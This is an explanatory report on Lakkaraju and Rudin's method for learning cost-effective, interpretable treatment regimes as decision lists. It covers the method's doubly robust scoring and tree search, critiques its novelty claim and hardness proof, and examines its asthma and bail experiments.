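# Lakkaraju and Rudin's "Learning Cost-Effective and Interpretable Treatment Regimes"

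## What problem does the paper address, and what was new in it?

A doctor who sees a patient with asthma symptoms must decide how much information to gather and whether to prescribe quick-relief medication or a long-term controller drug. Asking about age or past allergies takes a moment, but a spirometry test, which measures how much air a patient can blow out and how fast, takes equipment and effort. A methacholine test, in which the patient inhales a substance that makes sensitive airways tighten, is harder on the patient. A judge deciding on bail is in a similar position, since someone has to find the defendant's past addresses or run a drug test before the judge can use that information. *Learning Cost-Effective and Interpretable Treatment Regimes* (Lakkaraju and Rudin, 2017) presents a method that uses past records to learn what information to gather and what to decide, treating the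 two choices together. It produces a short list of if-then rules that a doctor or judge can read.

Himabindu Lakkaraju was then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, and Cynthia Rudin was at Duke. Rudin also sat on the committee for Lakkaraju's thesis, *Human-centric machine learning* (2018). The work came out three times in six months. The first version, Lakkaraju and Rudin's *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes using Markov Decision Processes* (2016), was posted on 21 October and has both the asthma and the bail experiments. A short version, Lakkaraju and Rudin's *Learning Cost-Effective and Interpretable Regimes for Treatment Recommendation* (2016), followed on 23 November. It covers only asthma and gives the same results. The blog Nuit Blanche lists it among the papers from a workshop on interpretable machine learning at NIPS 2016, a large machine-learning conference.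 The full paper appeared in April 2017 in the proceedings of AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics.

Statisticians call a rule of this kind a treatment regime. It takes a person's recorded characteristics, such as age or a test result, and recommends one treatment. In the bail data, the treatment is the form of release. *Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes*, by Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2015), includes an early example from a 1985 breast cancer analysis by Gail and Simon. Under that regime, patients aged 50 or under with a progesterone receptor level of 10 or less get chemotherapy alone, and everyone else gets chemotherapy with tamoxifen. Zhang and colleagues compare regimes by the average outcome that would result if the whole population received the treatments a regime recommends. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic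 Treatment Regimes* uses the same measure for dynamic regimes, which adjust a patient's treatment over time as the patient changes. Lakkaraju and Rudin's regimes are simpler, with one treatment decision per person.

Lakkaraju and Rudin have to estimate that average from observational data, which are records of what doctors and judges did, without randomly assigned treatments. Each record has a person's characteristics, the treatment they received and a score for the outcome. For a patient who took a controller drug, the record has the time to the next asthma attack on that drug. It doesn't have the counterfactual outcome, which is how long the same patient would have gone without an attack on a quick-relief drug. Comparing raw averages for the two drugs would be misleading if doctors gave controller drugs mostly to sicker patients. Lakkaraju and Rudin therefore use a doubly robust estimate,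 which combines a model of outcomes with a model of who received which treatment.

Lakkaraju and Rudin write each regime as a decision list, an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a person determines their treatment. A default rule at the end covers everyone else. Each condition is one simple check or several joined by "and", such as being female and 40 or over.

A regime has two costs. The treatment cost is the burden of the treatment, which in the asthma data is 10 for quick relief and 15 for controller drugs. The assessment cost is the cost of finding out the characteristics needed to reach a decision. A question about age or a cough costs 1, a peak-flow test 2, spirometry 4 and methacholine 6. Lakkaraju and Rudin set these asthma costs, which are not in dollars, by the physical, mental or monetary inconvenience to patients. They set the bail costs after discussions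 with subject experts, giving higher numbers to facts that are harder to obtain.

### How a list saves tests

A person pays only for the characteristics in the rules down to the one that fits. Write $d(e)$ for the cost of finding out characteristic $e$, and $N_\ell$ for the set of characteristics that appear anywhere in the first $\ell$ rules. The assessment cost for someone whom rule $\ell$ is the first to fit is then

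$$C_\ell = \sum_{e \in N_\ell} d(e).$$

Because $N_\ell$ is a set, a characteristic that turns up in several rules counts once.

The method learned a seven-line list from the bail records. The list assigns defendants either to release on personal recognizance, where the defendant only promises to return to court (treatment cost 20), or to release on conditions or bond (treatment cost 40). Lakkaraju and Rudin print the list and the cost of each characteristic. The running totals below are this report's own calculations from those figures.

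| Rule | Who fits it | Release | New facts needed | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman, minor charge, no previous offense | Recognizance | Gender, charge, previous offenses (1 each) | 3 |
| 2 | Previous offense and prior arrest | Conditions | Prior arrests (1) | 4 |
| 3 | Misdemeanor charge, aged 30 or under | Conditions | Age (1) | 5 |
| 4 | Aged 50 or over, no prior arrest | Recognizance | None | 5 |
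| 5 | Single, pays no rent, misdemeanor charge | Conditions | Marital status, rent (2 each) | 9 |
| 6 | Five or more addresses in the past year | Conditions | Past addresses (2) | 11 |
| Default | Everyone else | Recognizance | None | 11 |

The first rule decides the case of a woman with a driving offense and a clean record, and the court needs to learn only three facts about her. Rule 3 decides the case of a 24-year-old man with no record and a misdemeanor charge, at an assessment cost of 5. Assessing all thirteen characteristics in the data would cost 28 per defendant. The two most expensive, mental illness and drug tests at 6 each, are not in the list.

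The order of the rules affects the treatments as well as the cost. If the rule about addresses moved to the top, every defendant would cost at least 2 to assess, and the woman with the driving offense would cost 5 instead of 3. If she had lived at five addresses that year, she would also get conditional release, whereas under the printed list she is released on her word. So choosing a set of good rules first and sorting them by cost afterwards would not work.

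The formula for assessment cost is also a little crude, because it counts every characteristic in every rule a person passes, including those the court doesn't need to check. For example, a man of 40 with no previous offenses, a charge more serious than a misdemeanor and a single address reaches the default rule at a cost of 11. Four facts are enough to take him there: his charge excludes him from rules 1, 3 and 5, his lack of previous offenses from rule 2, his age from rule 4 and his single address from rule 6. Together they cost 5. The formula still adds the other 6, although the court doesn't need to ask whether he is single or pays rent, since rule 5 covers only misdemeanors and the court has known his charge since rule 1.

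### Was it the first?

Lakkaraju and Rudin say that their framework is, to the best of their knowledge, the first to combine good outcomes, low costs for both treatment and gathering information, and a readable form. They repeat this claim in the short asthma version and add that existing methods for learning treatment regimes account for neither cost.

The remark about information is wrong. The counterexample is a paper by Zhang and colleagues, which Lakkaraju and Rudin knew well. Their experiments compare against its method under the name IPTL. Zhang and colleagues had already written regimes as decision lists and scored a list with the same doubly robust formula. They had also noticed that a list can require fewer tests, because it "short circuits" measurement. Their example is a list for chronic depression that uses four questionnaire scores. Patients with a somatic anxiety score above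 1 and a retardation score above 2 get the drug nefazodone straight away, so nobody has to collect their other two scores.

They put this into a formula as well. In the notation above, the expected measurement cost of a list $\pi$ with $L$ rules and a default is

$$N(\pi) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} C_\ell\, p_\ell + C_L\, p_0,$$

where $p_\ell$ is the share of patients whom rule $\ell$ is the first to fit and $p_0$ is the share who reach the default. This is the average assessment cost under another name. Zhang and colleagues did count every characteristic as 1, "for simplicity", so that a blood test weighs no more than a date of birth. But they added that the count extends easily to a cost that reflects risk, burden and availability. Unequal prices were a step they had pointed out and left for others to take.

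Lakkaraju and Rudin concede half of this when they describe their baselines, noting that IPTL minimizes the number of characteristics needed to decide a person's treatment. That number equals the cost when every characteristic costs 1.

Zhang and colleagues' method first looks for a list with the highest estimated outcome and uses cost only to choose among lists that tie, so it never accepts a worse estimated outcome to save a test. Ties arise because one regime can be written as several different lists. Suppose patients over 60 should get drug A, while for younger patients a blood test decides between B and C. A list that starts with age requires the blood test only for younger patients. A list that starts with "60 or under and a positive blood test" can assign the same drugs, but it requires the test for everyone. If half the patients are over 60 and each fact costs 1 to obtain, the average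 cost per patient is 1.5 for the first list and 2 for the second, so the method picks the first.

Lakkaraju and Rudin put everything into one sum, and look for the list that maximizes

$$\lambda_1 g_1 - \lambda_2 g_2 - \lambda_3 g_3.$$

Here $g_1$ is the estimated average outcome, $g_2$ the average assessment cost and $g_3$ the average treatment cost. The $\lambda$'s are non-negative weights that set the trade-off between them. Under this weighted sum, a list with lower costs can beat one with a slightly better outcome. Suppose one list has an average outcome of 80 and an assessment cost of 12, another has 79.5 and 5, and their treatment costs are equal. The first list wins under Zhang and colleagues' criterion regardless of assessment cost, but the second wins under the weighted sum when $\lambda_2$ exceeds one fourteenth of $\lambda_1$.

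The older method, by Zhang and colleagues, limits the length of its lists as well as seeking good outcomes. It allows at most two characteristics per rule and stops adding rules once the estimated gain is small compared with its statistical uncertainty. On the depression data, its list needed four characteristics where a regression-based regime needed twenty-four, but its estimated depression score was somewhat worse, at 12.9 against 11.8 (lower is better). That loss came from the restrictions on the form of the list. The method gave a hospital no way to specify how many points of outcome a test was worth.

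Treatment cost is the clearer addition. The depression trial compared nefazodone, psychotherapy and the two combined, and Zhang and colleagues note in introducing it that the combination is far more expensive and burdensome than either treatment alone. They wanted to reserve the combination for patients who would benefit significantly. They needed a term like $g_3$ for this, but their criterion doesn't penalize expensive treatments, and the default rule of the list they obtained gives the combination to everyone not covered by the first two rules.

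Statisticians had begun to address scarce treatment in a different way. In *Optimal Individualized Treatments in Resource-Limited Settings*, which appeared five months before the first version of Lakkaraju and Rudin's paper, Luedtke and van der Laan (2016) look for the best rule when only a fixed share of the population can receive a treatment. Their rule treats people whose expected benefit exceeds a cut-off, which is set to keep the share treated within the limit. Without assessment costs and the list format, Lakkaraju and Rudin's objective leads to a similar rule, giving the more expensive of two treatments only to people whose expected gain exceeds $\lambda_3/\lambda_1$ times the difference in treatment cost. However, Luedtke and van der Laan did not include the cost of tests or require a rule that a clinician could read.

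The paper's claim to be first is therefore correct for the combination but not for one of its parts. Decision lists, the outcome estimate and a measure of testing cost had all been published by 2015. The formulation's new element was a single objective that trades off outcome, assessment cost and treatment cost.

Lakkaraju and Rudin also search differently, using a tree search called UCT that tries many sequences of rules and can reverse an early choice. Zhang and colleagues build a list greedily. They find the best single rule, hold it fixed while they look for the best second rule, and so on. They partly compensate by also trying each rule with its condition negated and its treatments swapped, but they can still reject a rule at the first step that gains little by itself but would start a good longer list.

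The older paper, by Zhang and colleagues, had nothing like the bail application. Its two real datasets came from randomized clinical trials, with 1,164 breast cancer patients and 647 depression patients. Lakkaraju and Rudin applied the idea to records of 86,152 defendants and 60,048 asthma patients, whose treatments had been chosen by judges and doctors. Randomization protects a trial from unmeasured confounders, which are things that influence both the treatment and the outcome but are missing from the data. With observational records, the analyst has to assume that there are none, and Zhang and colleagues had already warned that the data cannot test this assumption.

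## How does the method score a list of rules and search for a good one?

Lakkaraju and Rudin's doubly robust estimate rests on two models, which they fit to the records before any search begins. A linear regression predicts the outcome $\hat y(x_i,a)$ of a person with characteristics $x_i$ under treatment $a$. A logistic regression estimates the propensity $\hat\omega(x_i,a)$. In *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes using Markov Decision Processes*, person $i$'s score for treatment $a$ is

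$$o(i,a) = \left[\hat y(x_i,a) + \frac{\mathbb{1}(a_i=a)}{\hat\omega(x_i,a)}\bigl(y_i-\hat y(x_i,a)\bigr)\right]\mathbb{1}(\pi(x_i)=a).$$

Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement after it is true and 0 otherwise. The last one keeps only the score for the treatment that the list $\pi$ recommends. Inside the square brackets, the first term is the prediction. The second term is a correction for people who actually received $a$, which is the difference between their outcome $y_i$ and the prediction, divided by the propensity. The estimated average outcome, $g_1$, is the average of these scores over everyone in the data.

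Asthma outcomes range from 0, for an attack within two weeks, to 100, for at least four months without one. A patient who took a controller drug with a propensity of 0.5, a predicted outcome of 70 and an actual outcome of 100 would get a score of 70 + 30/0.5 = 130, well above the scale's maximum. If the patient had an attack within two weeks instead, the score would be 70 − 70/0.5 = −70. With a propensity of 0.1, an outcome of 100 would give a score of 70 + 30/0.1 = 370.

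One person's score is very noisy, but the average can still be right. Suppose patients like this one would average 80 on controller drugs, and the regression wrongly predicts 70. Half of them took quick relief, so they get no correction and score 70. The other half took controller drugs and score 70 + 10/0.5 = 90 on average. The overall average is then 80, the correct value. If the regression is right and the propensity is wrong, the gaps between actual and predicted outcomes average zero, so the correction still averages zero after dividing by the wrong propensity. The estimate fails when both models are wrong. With a prediction of 70 and an estimated propensity of 0.25 instead of the true 0.5, the average comes out at 90 instead of 80.

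The noise matters most for small groups. If single scores have a standard deviation of 60, the standard error of the average is 0.6 for 10,000 people but 6 for 100 people. A search that compares thousands of rules will tend to favor rules for small groups that happened to do well. Bertsimas, Dunn and Mundru (2019), in *Optimal Prescriptive Trees*, warn that dividing by estimated propensities can make estimates unstable in small samples.

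*Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes using Markov Decision Processes* describes the estimate as unbiased if either model is correct. The estimate also requires assumptions about the data, which Drissi, Ettl and colleagues (2026) state for a similar estimate in *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)*. There must be no unmeasured confounders. This assumption fails if a doctor prescribes controller drugs to patients who look exhausted but doesn't record the exhaustion. Every kind of person must also have had some chance of receiving each treatment. If judges never released a certain kind of defendant on recognizance, the data can't show how those defendants would behave if released that way, although a logistic regression will still produce a small positive propensity for them. Finally, the recorded outcome must be the one that the recorded treatment would produce.

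Lakkaraju and Rudin say only that they fitted a linear regression to predict outcomes. If the regression just adds a fixed amount for each treatment, it predicts the same difference between two drugs for every patient. Predicting that controller drugs help some patients more than others requires terms that combine treatment with patient characteristics, or a separate regression for each drug.

### What the weights do

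Only the ratios of the weights in the objective $\lambda_1 g_1 - \lambda_2 g_2 - \lambda_3 g_3$ matter, because doubling all three leaves the ranking of lists unchanged. The ratio $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ is the number of outcome points that one unit of assessment cost is worth. At 0.5, giving everyone a methacholine test, which costs 6, is worthwhile only if it raises the average outcome by more than 3 points. The ratio $\lambda_3/\lambda_1$ is the equivalent for treatment cost. At 0.2, a controller drug, which costs 5 more than quick relief, is worthwhile only if it improves a patient's expected outcome by more than 1 point. Lakkaraju and Rudin tuned the weights on a small, set-aside part of the data.

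The method does not penalize long lists. Lakkaraju and Rudin expect the assessment cost to keep lists short, and it does discourage rules that need new facts. But a rule that reuses known facts, like the fourth rule of the bail list, adds nothing to that cost, so a list could have twenty rules about age and gender at an assessment cost of 2.

Maximizing a weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose three lists have equal treatment costs. List A has an average outcome of 80 and an average assessment cost of 12, list B has 76 and 2, and list C has 77.5 and 8. A hospital that can afford an average assessment cost of 8 should choose C. But C scores higher than A only if a unit of assessment cost counts for more than 0.625 points of outcome, and higher than B only if it counts for less than 0.25, so no choice of weights selects C.

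### Where the rules come from

The search uses only conditions from a set of patterns that occur often in the data. Lakkaraju and Rudin collect these patterns first, using a frequent-pattern algorithm such as Apriori. Apriori counts how many people satisfy each single condition, such as "female" or "aged 40 or over", and drops any condition whose count is below a chosen threshold. It then joins the remaining conditions into pairs, counts again, and continues with larger combinations. Dropping rare conditions early saves a lot of counting, because every combination that contains one is also too rare. For example, "female and aged 40 or over" can't be more common than "female".

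The method then pairs each pattern with each treatment to make candidate rules. With 1,000 patterns and two treatments, there would be 2,000 candidate rules and about $6 \times 10^{19}$ ordered lists of six. The threshold protects against rules based on a few patients who happened to do well, but it also excludes rare groups who may need different care, so even a perfect search would find only the best list made from common patterns. At a threshold of 1%, for example, a pattern found in 500 of the 60,048 asthma patients could never become a rule.

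### Building a list one rule at a time

Lakkaraju and Rudin treat building a list as a Markov decision process, a standard model for a series of choices. Each state is a partly built list. For each person in the data, the state records the characteristics needed to apply the list so far and any treatment assigned. Each action adds a rule, which assigns a treatment to everyone who matches the rule and has no treatment yet. The final action adds a default treatment for everyone left, which completes the list.

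Each action's reward is its contribution to the objective. Suppose $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_3 = 0.2$, and the first rule gives controller drugs to patients who wheeze. If 40 of 100 patients wheeze and their scores for controller drugs average 75, the rule earns 0.4 × 75 = 30 for outcomes. It loses 0.5 because all 100 patients have to answer a question that costs 1, and 0.2 × 0.4 × 15 = 1.2 for the cost of the drugs. Its reward is therefore 28.3. If the other 60 patients get quick relief by default, with an average score of 80, the default earns 0.6 × 80 = 48 for outcomes and loses 1.2 for the cost of treatment, so its reward is 46.8. The finished list's value is the total, 75.1.

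To decide which rules to try, Lakkaraju and Rudin use UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". Each iteration starts from the empty list, adds rules until the list is complete, and uses the result to update the average value of each choice it made on the way. At a state that the search has visited $n$ times, the standard formula picks the action with the highest

$$\bar v_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_a}},$$

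where $\bar v_a$ is the average value of lists built after action $a$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$. The second term is a bonus for rules that the search has rarely tried. After 100 visits, a rule tried 60 times with an average of 0.75 gets 1.14, while a rule tried 5 times with an average of 0.70 gets 2.06, so the search tries the second rule next. This is how UCT can reverse an early choice.

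### When can the search discard a branch?

Lakkaraju and Rudin also compute a ceiling on the value of every list that starts in a given way. They take the reward earned so far and add

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{N}\sum_{i \in U^c} \max_t o(i,t),$$

where $N$ is the number of people in the data and $U^c$ is the set of people who have no treatment yet. (Here $o$ leaves out its last factor, since the list hasn't chosen their treatments.) This assumes that each remaining person gets the treatment with their highest score, with no treatment cost and no more tests. No real list can do better, because costs are never negative and each person can receive only one treatment.

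In the wheezing example, suppose the best scores of the other 60 patients average 88. The ceiling is then 28.3 + 0.6 × 88 = 81.1. If the search has already found a complete list that scores 82, it can safely block the wheezing rule as a first rule, because no list that starts with it can score above 81.1. The search also blocks a rule when the ceiling is below the score from ending the current list immediately with the best default.

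The ceiling is often far too high because it takes the better of two noisy scores for each person. Suppose two patients with identical characteristics both took controller drugs. One scores 130 for controller drugs and the other scores −70, while both score 60 for quick relief. Any list must give both patients the same treatment, so their average can't exceed 60. The ceiling uses 130 for one and 60 for the other, an average of 95. A ceiling this loose is safe, but it rules out few branches.

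Lakkaraju and Rudin stopped the search after 50,000 iterations. With 2,000 candidate rules, there are about 4 million ways to choose the first two rules in order. Each iteration tries at most one of them, so 50,000 iterations cover at most 1.25%. The search can prove that its list is the best only if it has explored or blocked every other branch. UCT's use of averages makes the search more likely to miss a better list, since a first rule that leads to one excellent list and many poor ones will have a low average.

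A partial guarantee would still be useful. If the best list found is worth 78 and the highest upper bound among the open branches is 79, no list can be more than one point better. Lakkaraju and Rudin don't report such a gap. Tree search can provide one, and *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) presents a version that gives valid upper and lower bounds whenever it stops, for problems in which the effects of actions are uncertain.

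### Two mismatches in the formulas

*Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes using Markov Decision Processes* counts assessment costs differently in different equations. The equation for a person's assessment cost sums over rules 1 to $L$ and leaves out the default rule. It therefore gives people who reach the default an assessment cost of zero, although they have been checked against every rule. Suppose a list has one rule before the default, which gives controller drugs to the 10% of patients with a positive methacholine test. Everyone has to take the test, which costs 6, so the average assessment cost is 6, but the printed equation gives 0.6.

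The search reward does include assessment costs for people who reach the default. However, it adds the cost of every characteristic in a new rule, even if an earlier rule already required it. In the bail list, assessing a defendant who reaches the default costs 11 if each characteristic is counted once. The printed reward uses 16 because it counts the current charge three times and previous offenses, prior arrests and age twice each. The printed cost equation gives 0 for the same defendant.

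Both problems are easy to fix. The cost equation needs one more term, and the reward should count the cost of only those characteristics that the state doesn't already list as needed. We can't tell from the equations alone whether the code had the same errors. If it used the reward as printed, the blocking test would no longer be safe for the intended objective, because a list that reuses cheap characteristics would score worse than it should and the search might discard it.

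### Is finding the best list really hard?

The paper states that finding the best list is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method that always found it would also give fast solutions to a large family of other problems for which no fast method is known. The theorem is true if the score includes the cost of tests for people who reach the default, but the proof in the appendix of *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes using Markov Decision Processes* doesn't establish it.

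In their proof, Lakkaraju and Rudin rewrite an ordered list as an unordered set of rules. The list "if A then T1, else T2" becomes two rules, "A: T1" and "not A: T2". So that every list can be rewritten this way, they build a much larger collection of rules by attaching all combinations of negated conditions. Finding the best list then means choosing rules from this collection so that each person fits exactly one and the total cost is lowest. This is the weighted exact cover problem, which is NP-hard, and they conclude that finding the best list is NP-hard too.

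That is the wrong direction for a hardness proof, which has to start with a problem known to be hard and show that a fast method for finding the best list would also solve that problem. Writing a problem as a case of a hard one doesn't show that it is hard. For example, one can write sorting numbers as an integer program, but sorting is still easy.

The larger collection also grows exponentially with the number of patterns. In the appendix's example, two patterns and two treatments give 4 rules, which become 14 in the larger collection. By the same construction, 20 patterns and two treatments give 40 rules, which become 23,068,670.

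A sound proof can start from set cover, a standard NP-hard problem. Given some elements and a collection of sets that together contain them all, the task is to find the fewest sets that still do. The following argument turns any set cover problem into a problem about treatment lists:

1. Create one yes-or-no characteristic for each set, with an assessment cost of 1. The only candidate patterns are "characteristic $j$ is yes".
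2. Create one patient for each element, with a yes for every set that contains it. These patients need treatment T1.
3. Add many identical patients with no "yes" at all, who need treatment T0. No pattern fits them, so they always reach the default rule and pay for every characteristic in the list.
4. Give both treatments a cost of zero, and make the right treatment worth more than all possible assessment costs combined.

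The best list must then treat everyone correctly, so its default must be T0 and each element's patient must fit a T1 rule. The sets named in the list therefore cover all the elements. With $n$ elements and $m$ sets, $nm+1$ of the identical patients are enough to make one extra characteristic cost more than a better order could save. The best list therefore uses as few characteristics as possible, and they form a smallest cover.

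For example, suppose the elements are 1 to 4, the sets are A = {1, 2}, B = {3, 4} and C = {2, 3}, and there are 13 identical patients. A list that uses A and then B has a total assessment cost of 32, of which the identical patients account for 26. For a list that uses C, A and B, the total is 46. Both lists treat everyone correctly, so the first scores better, and A and B are the smallest cover. The translated problem stays small, so a fast method for finding the best list would give a fast method for set cover.

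Lakkaraju and Rudin point out that NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It doesn't rule out finding a provably best list on a particular dataset.

### Later methods with guarantees

Behrouz, Lécuyer and colleagues, including Rudin, later worked on this problem in *Fast optimization of weighted sparse decision trees* (2022). They remark that earlier methods for learning treatment lists and trees, including Lakkaraju and Rudin's, did not "fully optimize the policy" because the techniques weren't yet known. They treat choosing a treatment as a classification problem in which some mistakes count more than others. Their search for small decision trees uses a more complex model to guess how well any tree could do on part of the data, and stops working on that part once it finds a tree that matches the guess. They prove that, apart from a small penalty for tree size, the resulting tree's weighted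 error is at most the complex model's plus the errors that the best tree makes where the complex model is right. The tree is therefore close to the best if the complex model is good.

*Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees* (Cussens, Hatamyar and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that finds the best possible treatment tree of a chosen depth, using the same kind of doubly robust score as Lakkaraju and Rudin. It also compares a ceiling with the best result so far, but its ceiling is often tighter. Suppose the program has found the best result for trees that first split patients at age 40, and the next split to try is at 41. Only the 41-year-olds change sides, so the total can rise by at most the sum of the differences between their best and worst scores. If that isn't enough to beat the best tree so far, the program skips the split. In a simulation with 10,000 people, 60 yes-or-no characteristics,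 two treatments and trees of depth three, the average time fell from 40.86 minutes with an older program that also finds the best tree to 5.452 seconds, about 450 times faster. However, a tree of depth three checks at most three conditions per person, while a decision list can check many more.

A guarantee of this kind means only that the tree is the best one according to the scores used in the search. If an unmeasured confounder has distorted those scores, another tree may be better. *Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data* presents a method whose tree approaches the best one for new people as the number of records grows, but this result also assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders.

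The newest of these methods, by Drissi and colleagues, uses almost the same formulation as the flawed hardness proof. It chooses a limited number of rules so that each person fits exactly one. To avoid listing all possible rules, it first works on a simplified problem that allows fractions of rules, starting with a few rules and repeatedly looking for another that would improve the total. When no such rule exists, the total for the simplified problem is an upper limit on the total for the real one. The program then picks whole rules from those it has generated. The result may not be the best possible, but it falls short of the best by no more than its distance from the upper limit. Drissi and colleagues used the method to set prices for premium airline seats, and in a 17-week trial it raised upgrade revenue per booking by 6.9%.

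Neither Drissi and colleagues nor Cussens and colleagues include the cost of tests in their objectives. A formula in the 2016 appendix could add this cost to Drissi and colleagues' method, since it gives each rule a single cost that combines the outcomes of the people the rule covers, the characteristics it needs and the treatment it assigns.

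## What did the asthma and bail experiments find, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Lakkaraju and Rudin tested their method, CITR, on the records of 86,152 defendants and 60,048 asthma patients. They gave each recorded outcome a score from 0 to 100.

| Score | Defendant | Asthma patient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No problem recorded | No attack for at least four months |
| 66 | Failed to appear in court | No attack for two months |
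| 33 | Committed a non-violent crime | No attack for one month |
| 0 | Committed a violent crime | Attack within two weeks |

Lakkaraju and Rudin chose both these scores and the costs themselves, and the results depend on both. Preventing two missed court dates earns 68 points, slightly more than the 67 for preventing one non-violent crime. The asthma scale stops at four months, so a patient whose next attack comes in the fifth month gets the same score as one who never has another.

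The experiments compared CITR with three other methods. IPTL is the decision-list method of Zhang and colleagues. Outcome weighted learning (OWL) learns to predict which treatment people received, giving more weight to people who did well, so it tends to copy treatments that worked. The modified covariate approach (MCA) uses regression to model how the benefit of a treatment varies with people's characteristics. Neither OWL nor MCA produces a list of rules.

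To choose CITR's weights, Lakkaraju and Rudin set aside 5% of each dataset, about 4,300 defendants and 3,000 patients. They adjusted one weight at a time, looking for the list with the best average outcome among those with an average assessment cost of at most 4 and an average treatment cost of at most 30 for bail or 12 for asthma. They then used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after learning from the other nine.

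### The results

The table below gives the main results from *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes using Markov Decision Processes*. A reader calculated the shares from the average treatment costs. For example, recognizance costs 20 and conditional release costs 40, so an average of 31.09 means that about 55% of defendants were given conditional release.

| | Bail outcome | Bail assessment cost | Released on conditions | Asthma outcome | Asthma assessment cost | Given controller drugs |
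|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITR | 79.2 | 8.88 | 55% | 74.38 | 13.87 | 36% |
| IPTL | 77.6 | 14.53 | 76% | 71.88 | 18.58 | 37% |
| MCA | 73.4 | 19.03 | 77% | 70.32 | 19.53 | 40% |
| OWL (Gaussian version) | 72.9 | 28 | 76% | 71.02 | 25 | 48% |
| Judges or doctors | 69.37 | not given | 67% | 68.32 | not given | 46% |
| CITR, ignoring costs | 81.7 | 13.98 | 72% | 79.37 | 18.28 | 58% |

CITR beat IPTL by 1.6 points on bail, with 39% lower assessment costs, and by 2.5 points on asthma, with 25% lower assessment costs. The 1.6-point gain on bail is equivalent to about 47 fewer missed court dates or 16 fewer violent crimes per 1,000 defendants.

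The last row shows that the average outcome rose by 2.5 points on bail and 5 on asthma when Lakkaraju and Rudin removed both cost terms from the objective. Comparing this version with IPTL is the best test of the search itself, because both put outcomes first and have similar assessment costs. It beat IPTL by 4.1 points on bail and 7.5 on asthma. Part of that lead may come from longer rules, since IPTL allows only two characteristics per rule and one of CITR's asthma rules uses four.

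CITR recommends lighter treatment partly because of the limits its designers set. The asthma limit, an average treatment cost of 12, allows at most 40% of patients to get controller drugs, while the doctors prescribed them to 46%. The bail limit of 30 allows conditions for at most half of defendants, while the judges set them for 67%. When only the treatment-cost term was removed, the share of patients on controller drugs rose from 36% to 57%, and the average outcome rose by 3 points. If the two lists are otherwise similar, that is about 14 points for each additional patient on a controller drug. So by the paper's estimates, CITR saves money and inconvenience by withholding controller drugs from some patients who would do noticeably better on them.

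### Real outcomes against predicted ones

The averages for judges and doctors come from recorded outcomes, whereas CITR's are partly predictions. Lakkaraju and Rudin used the recorded outcome when a list recommended the treatment a person had received, and a linear regression's prediction when it recommended the other treatment. The same regression had helped to guide the search.

CITR's entire 9.8-point lead over the judges comes from defendants whose treatment it would change, because a person whose treatment stays the same contributes the same outcome to both averages. If it changes a quarter of the decisions, those defendants' scores have to improve by 39 points on average, which is more than the difference between missing a court date and having no problem. If it changes half, they have to improve by 20 points. The paper doesn't report how many decisions the lists would change.

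An unmeasured confounder could produce a lead like this even if the list did harm. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the records, but their doctors can tell that 50 have severe asthma and 50 have mild asthma. The doctors give the severe patients controller drugs, and those patients average 60. They give the mild patients quick relief, and those patients average 85. The overall average is 72.5. Because the regression has no data on severity, it predicts that all 100 patients would average 85 on quick relief. A list that gives everyone quick relief therefore scores 85, an apparent gain of 12.5 points. If the severe patients would really average 30 on quick relief, the true average under the list is 57.5, a loss of 15.

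Nobody can tell from the asthma records how much this happened, but the results are what one would expect if it did. The regime gave controller drugs to fewer patients than the doctors did, and outcomes appeared better. The same could be true of bail. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives judges' release decisions as a likely example of choices that depend on private information missing from the data.

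Cross-validation tests a list on people whom the search hasn't used, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the doctors' unrecorded reasons distort all ten parts of the data in the same way. With samples this large, random sampling error in the average outcome for a fixed list would be only about 0.2 points or less, so the leads are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still be due to bias.

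Comparing CITR with IPTL is fairer because the same regression fills in the missing outcomes for both, but the comparison still favors whichever list follows the regression more closely.

Lakkaraju and Rudin wrote in an earlier version, *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes using Markov Decision Processes*, that the algorithms' regimes "perform better than human experts" on both datasets. They were a little more cautious in the published paper, where they added the word "possibly".

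### The asthma list

Lakkaraju and Rudin give the following list for asthma. A reader calculated the running total of costs, counting each characteristic once. Respiratory history is missing from the paper's table of costs, so the reader assumed that it costs 1, like the other questions about a patient's history.

| Rule | Who fits it | Drug | New facts needed | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
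| 1 | Positive spirometry, previous asthma, high level of coughing | Controller | Spirometry (4), asthma history, cough (1 each) | 6 |
| 2 | Positive spirometry, no previous asthma | Quick relief | None | 6 |
| 3 | Woman aged 40 or over, short of breath, previous asthma | Controller | Shortness of breath, gender, age (1 each) | 9 |
| 4 | Positive peak-flow test, wheezing, no previous respiratory problem | Quick relief | Peak flow (2), wheezing, respiratory history (1 each) | 13 |
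| 5 | Chest pain, previous respiratory problem, positive methacholine test | Controller | Chest pain (1), methacholine (6) | 20 |
| Default | Everyone else | Quick relief | None | 20 |

Every patient needs spirometry because the first rule uses it. Lakkaraju and Rudin defend this by arguing that choosing a treatment would be harder without it. The unpleasant methacholine test comes last, and they report that only 8.23% of patients need it.

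Lakkaraju and Rudin also describe the list as recommending controller drugs when test results are positive and the patient has had asthma or respiratory problems before. The printed rules are narrower. For example, a 30-year-old man with previous asthma, positive spirometry and only a mild cough doesn't fit rule 1, and rule 3 covers only women of 40 or over. He gets quick relief unless he also has chest pain, a previous respiratory problem and a positive methacholine test.

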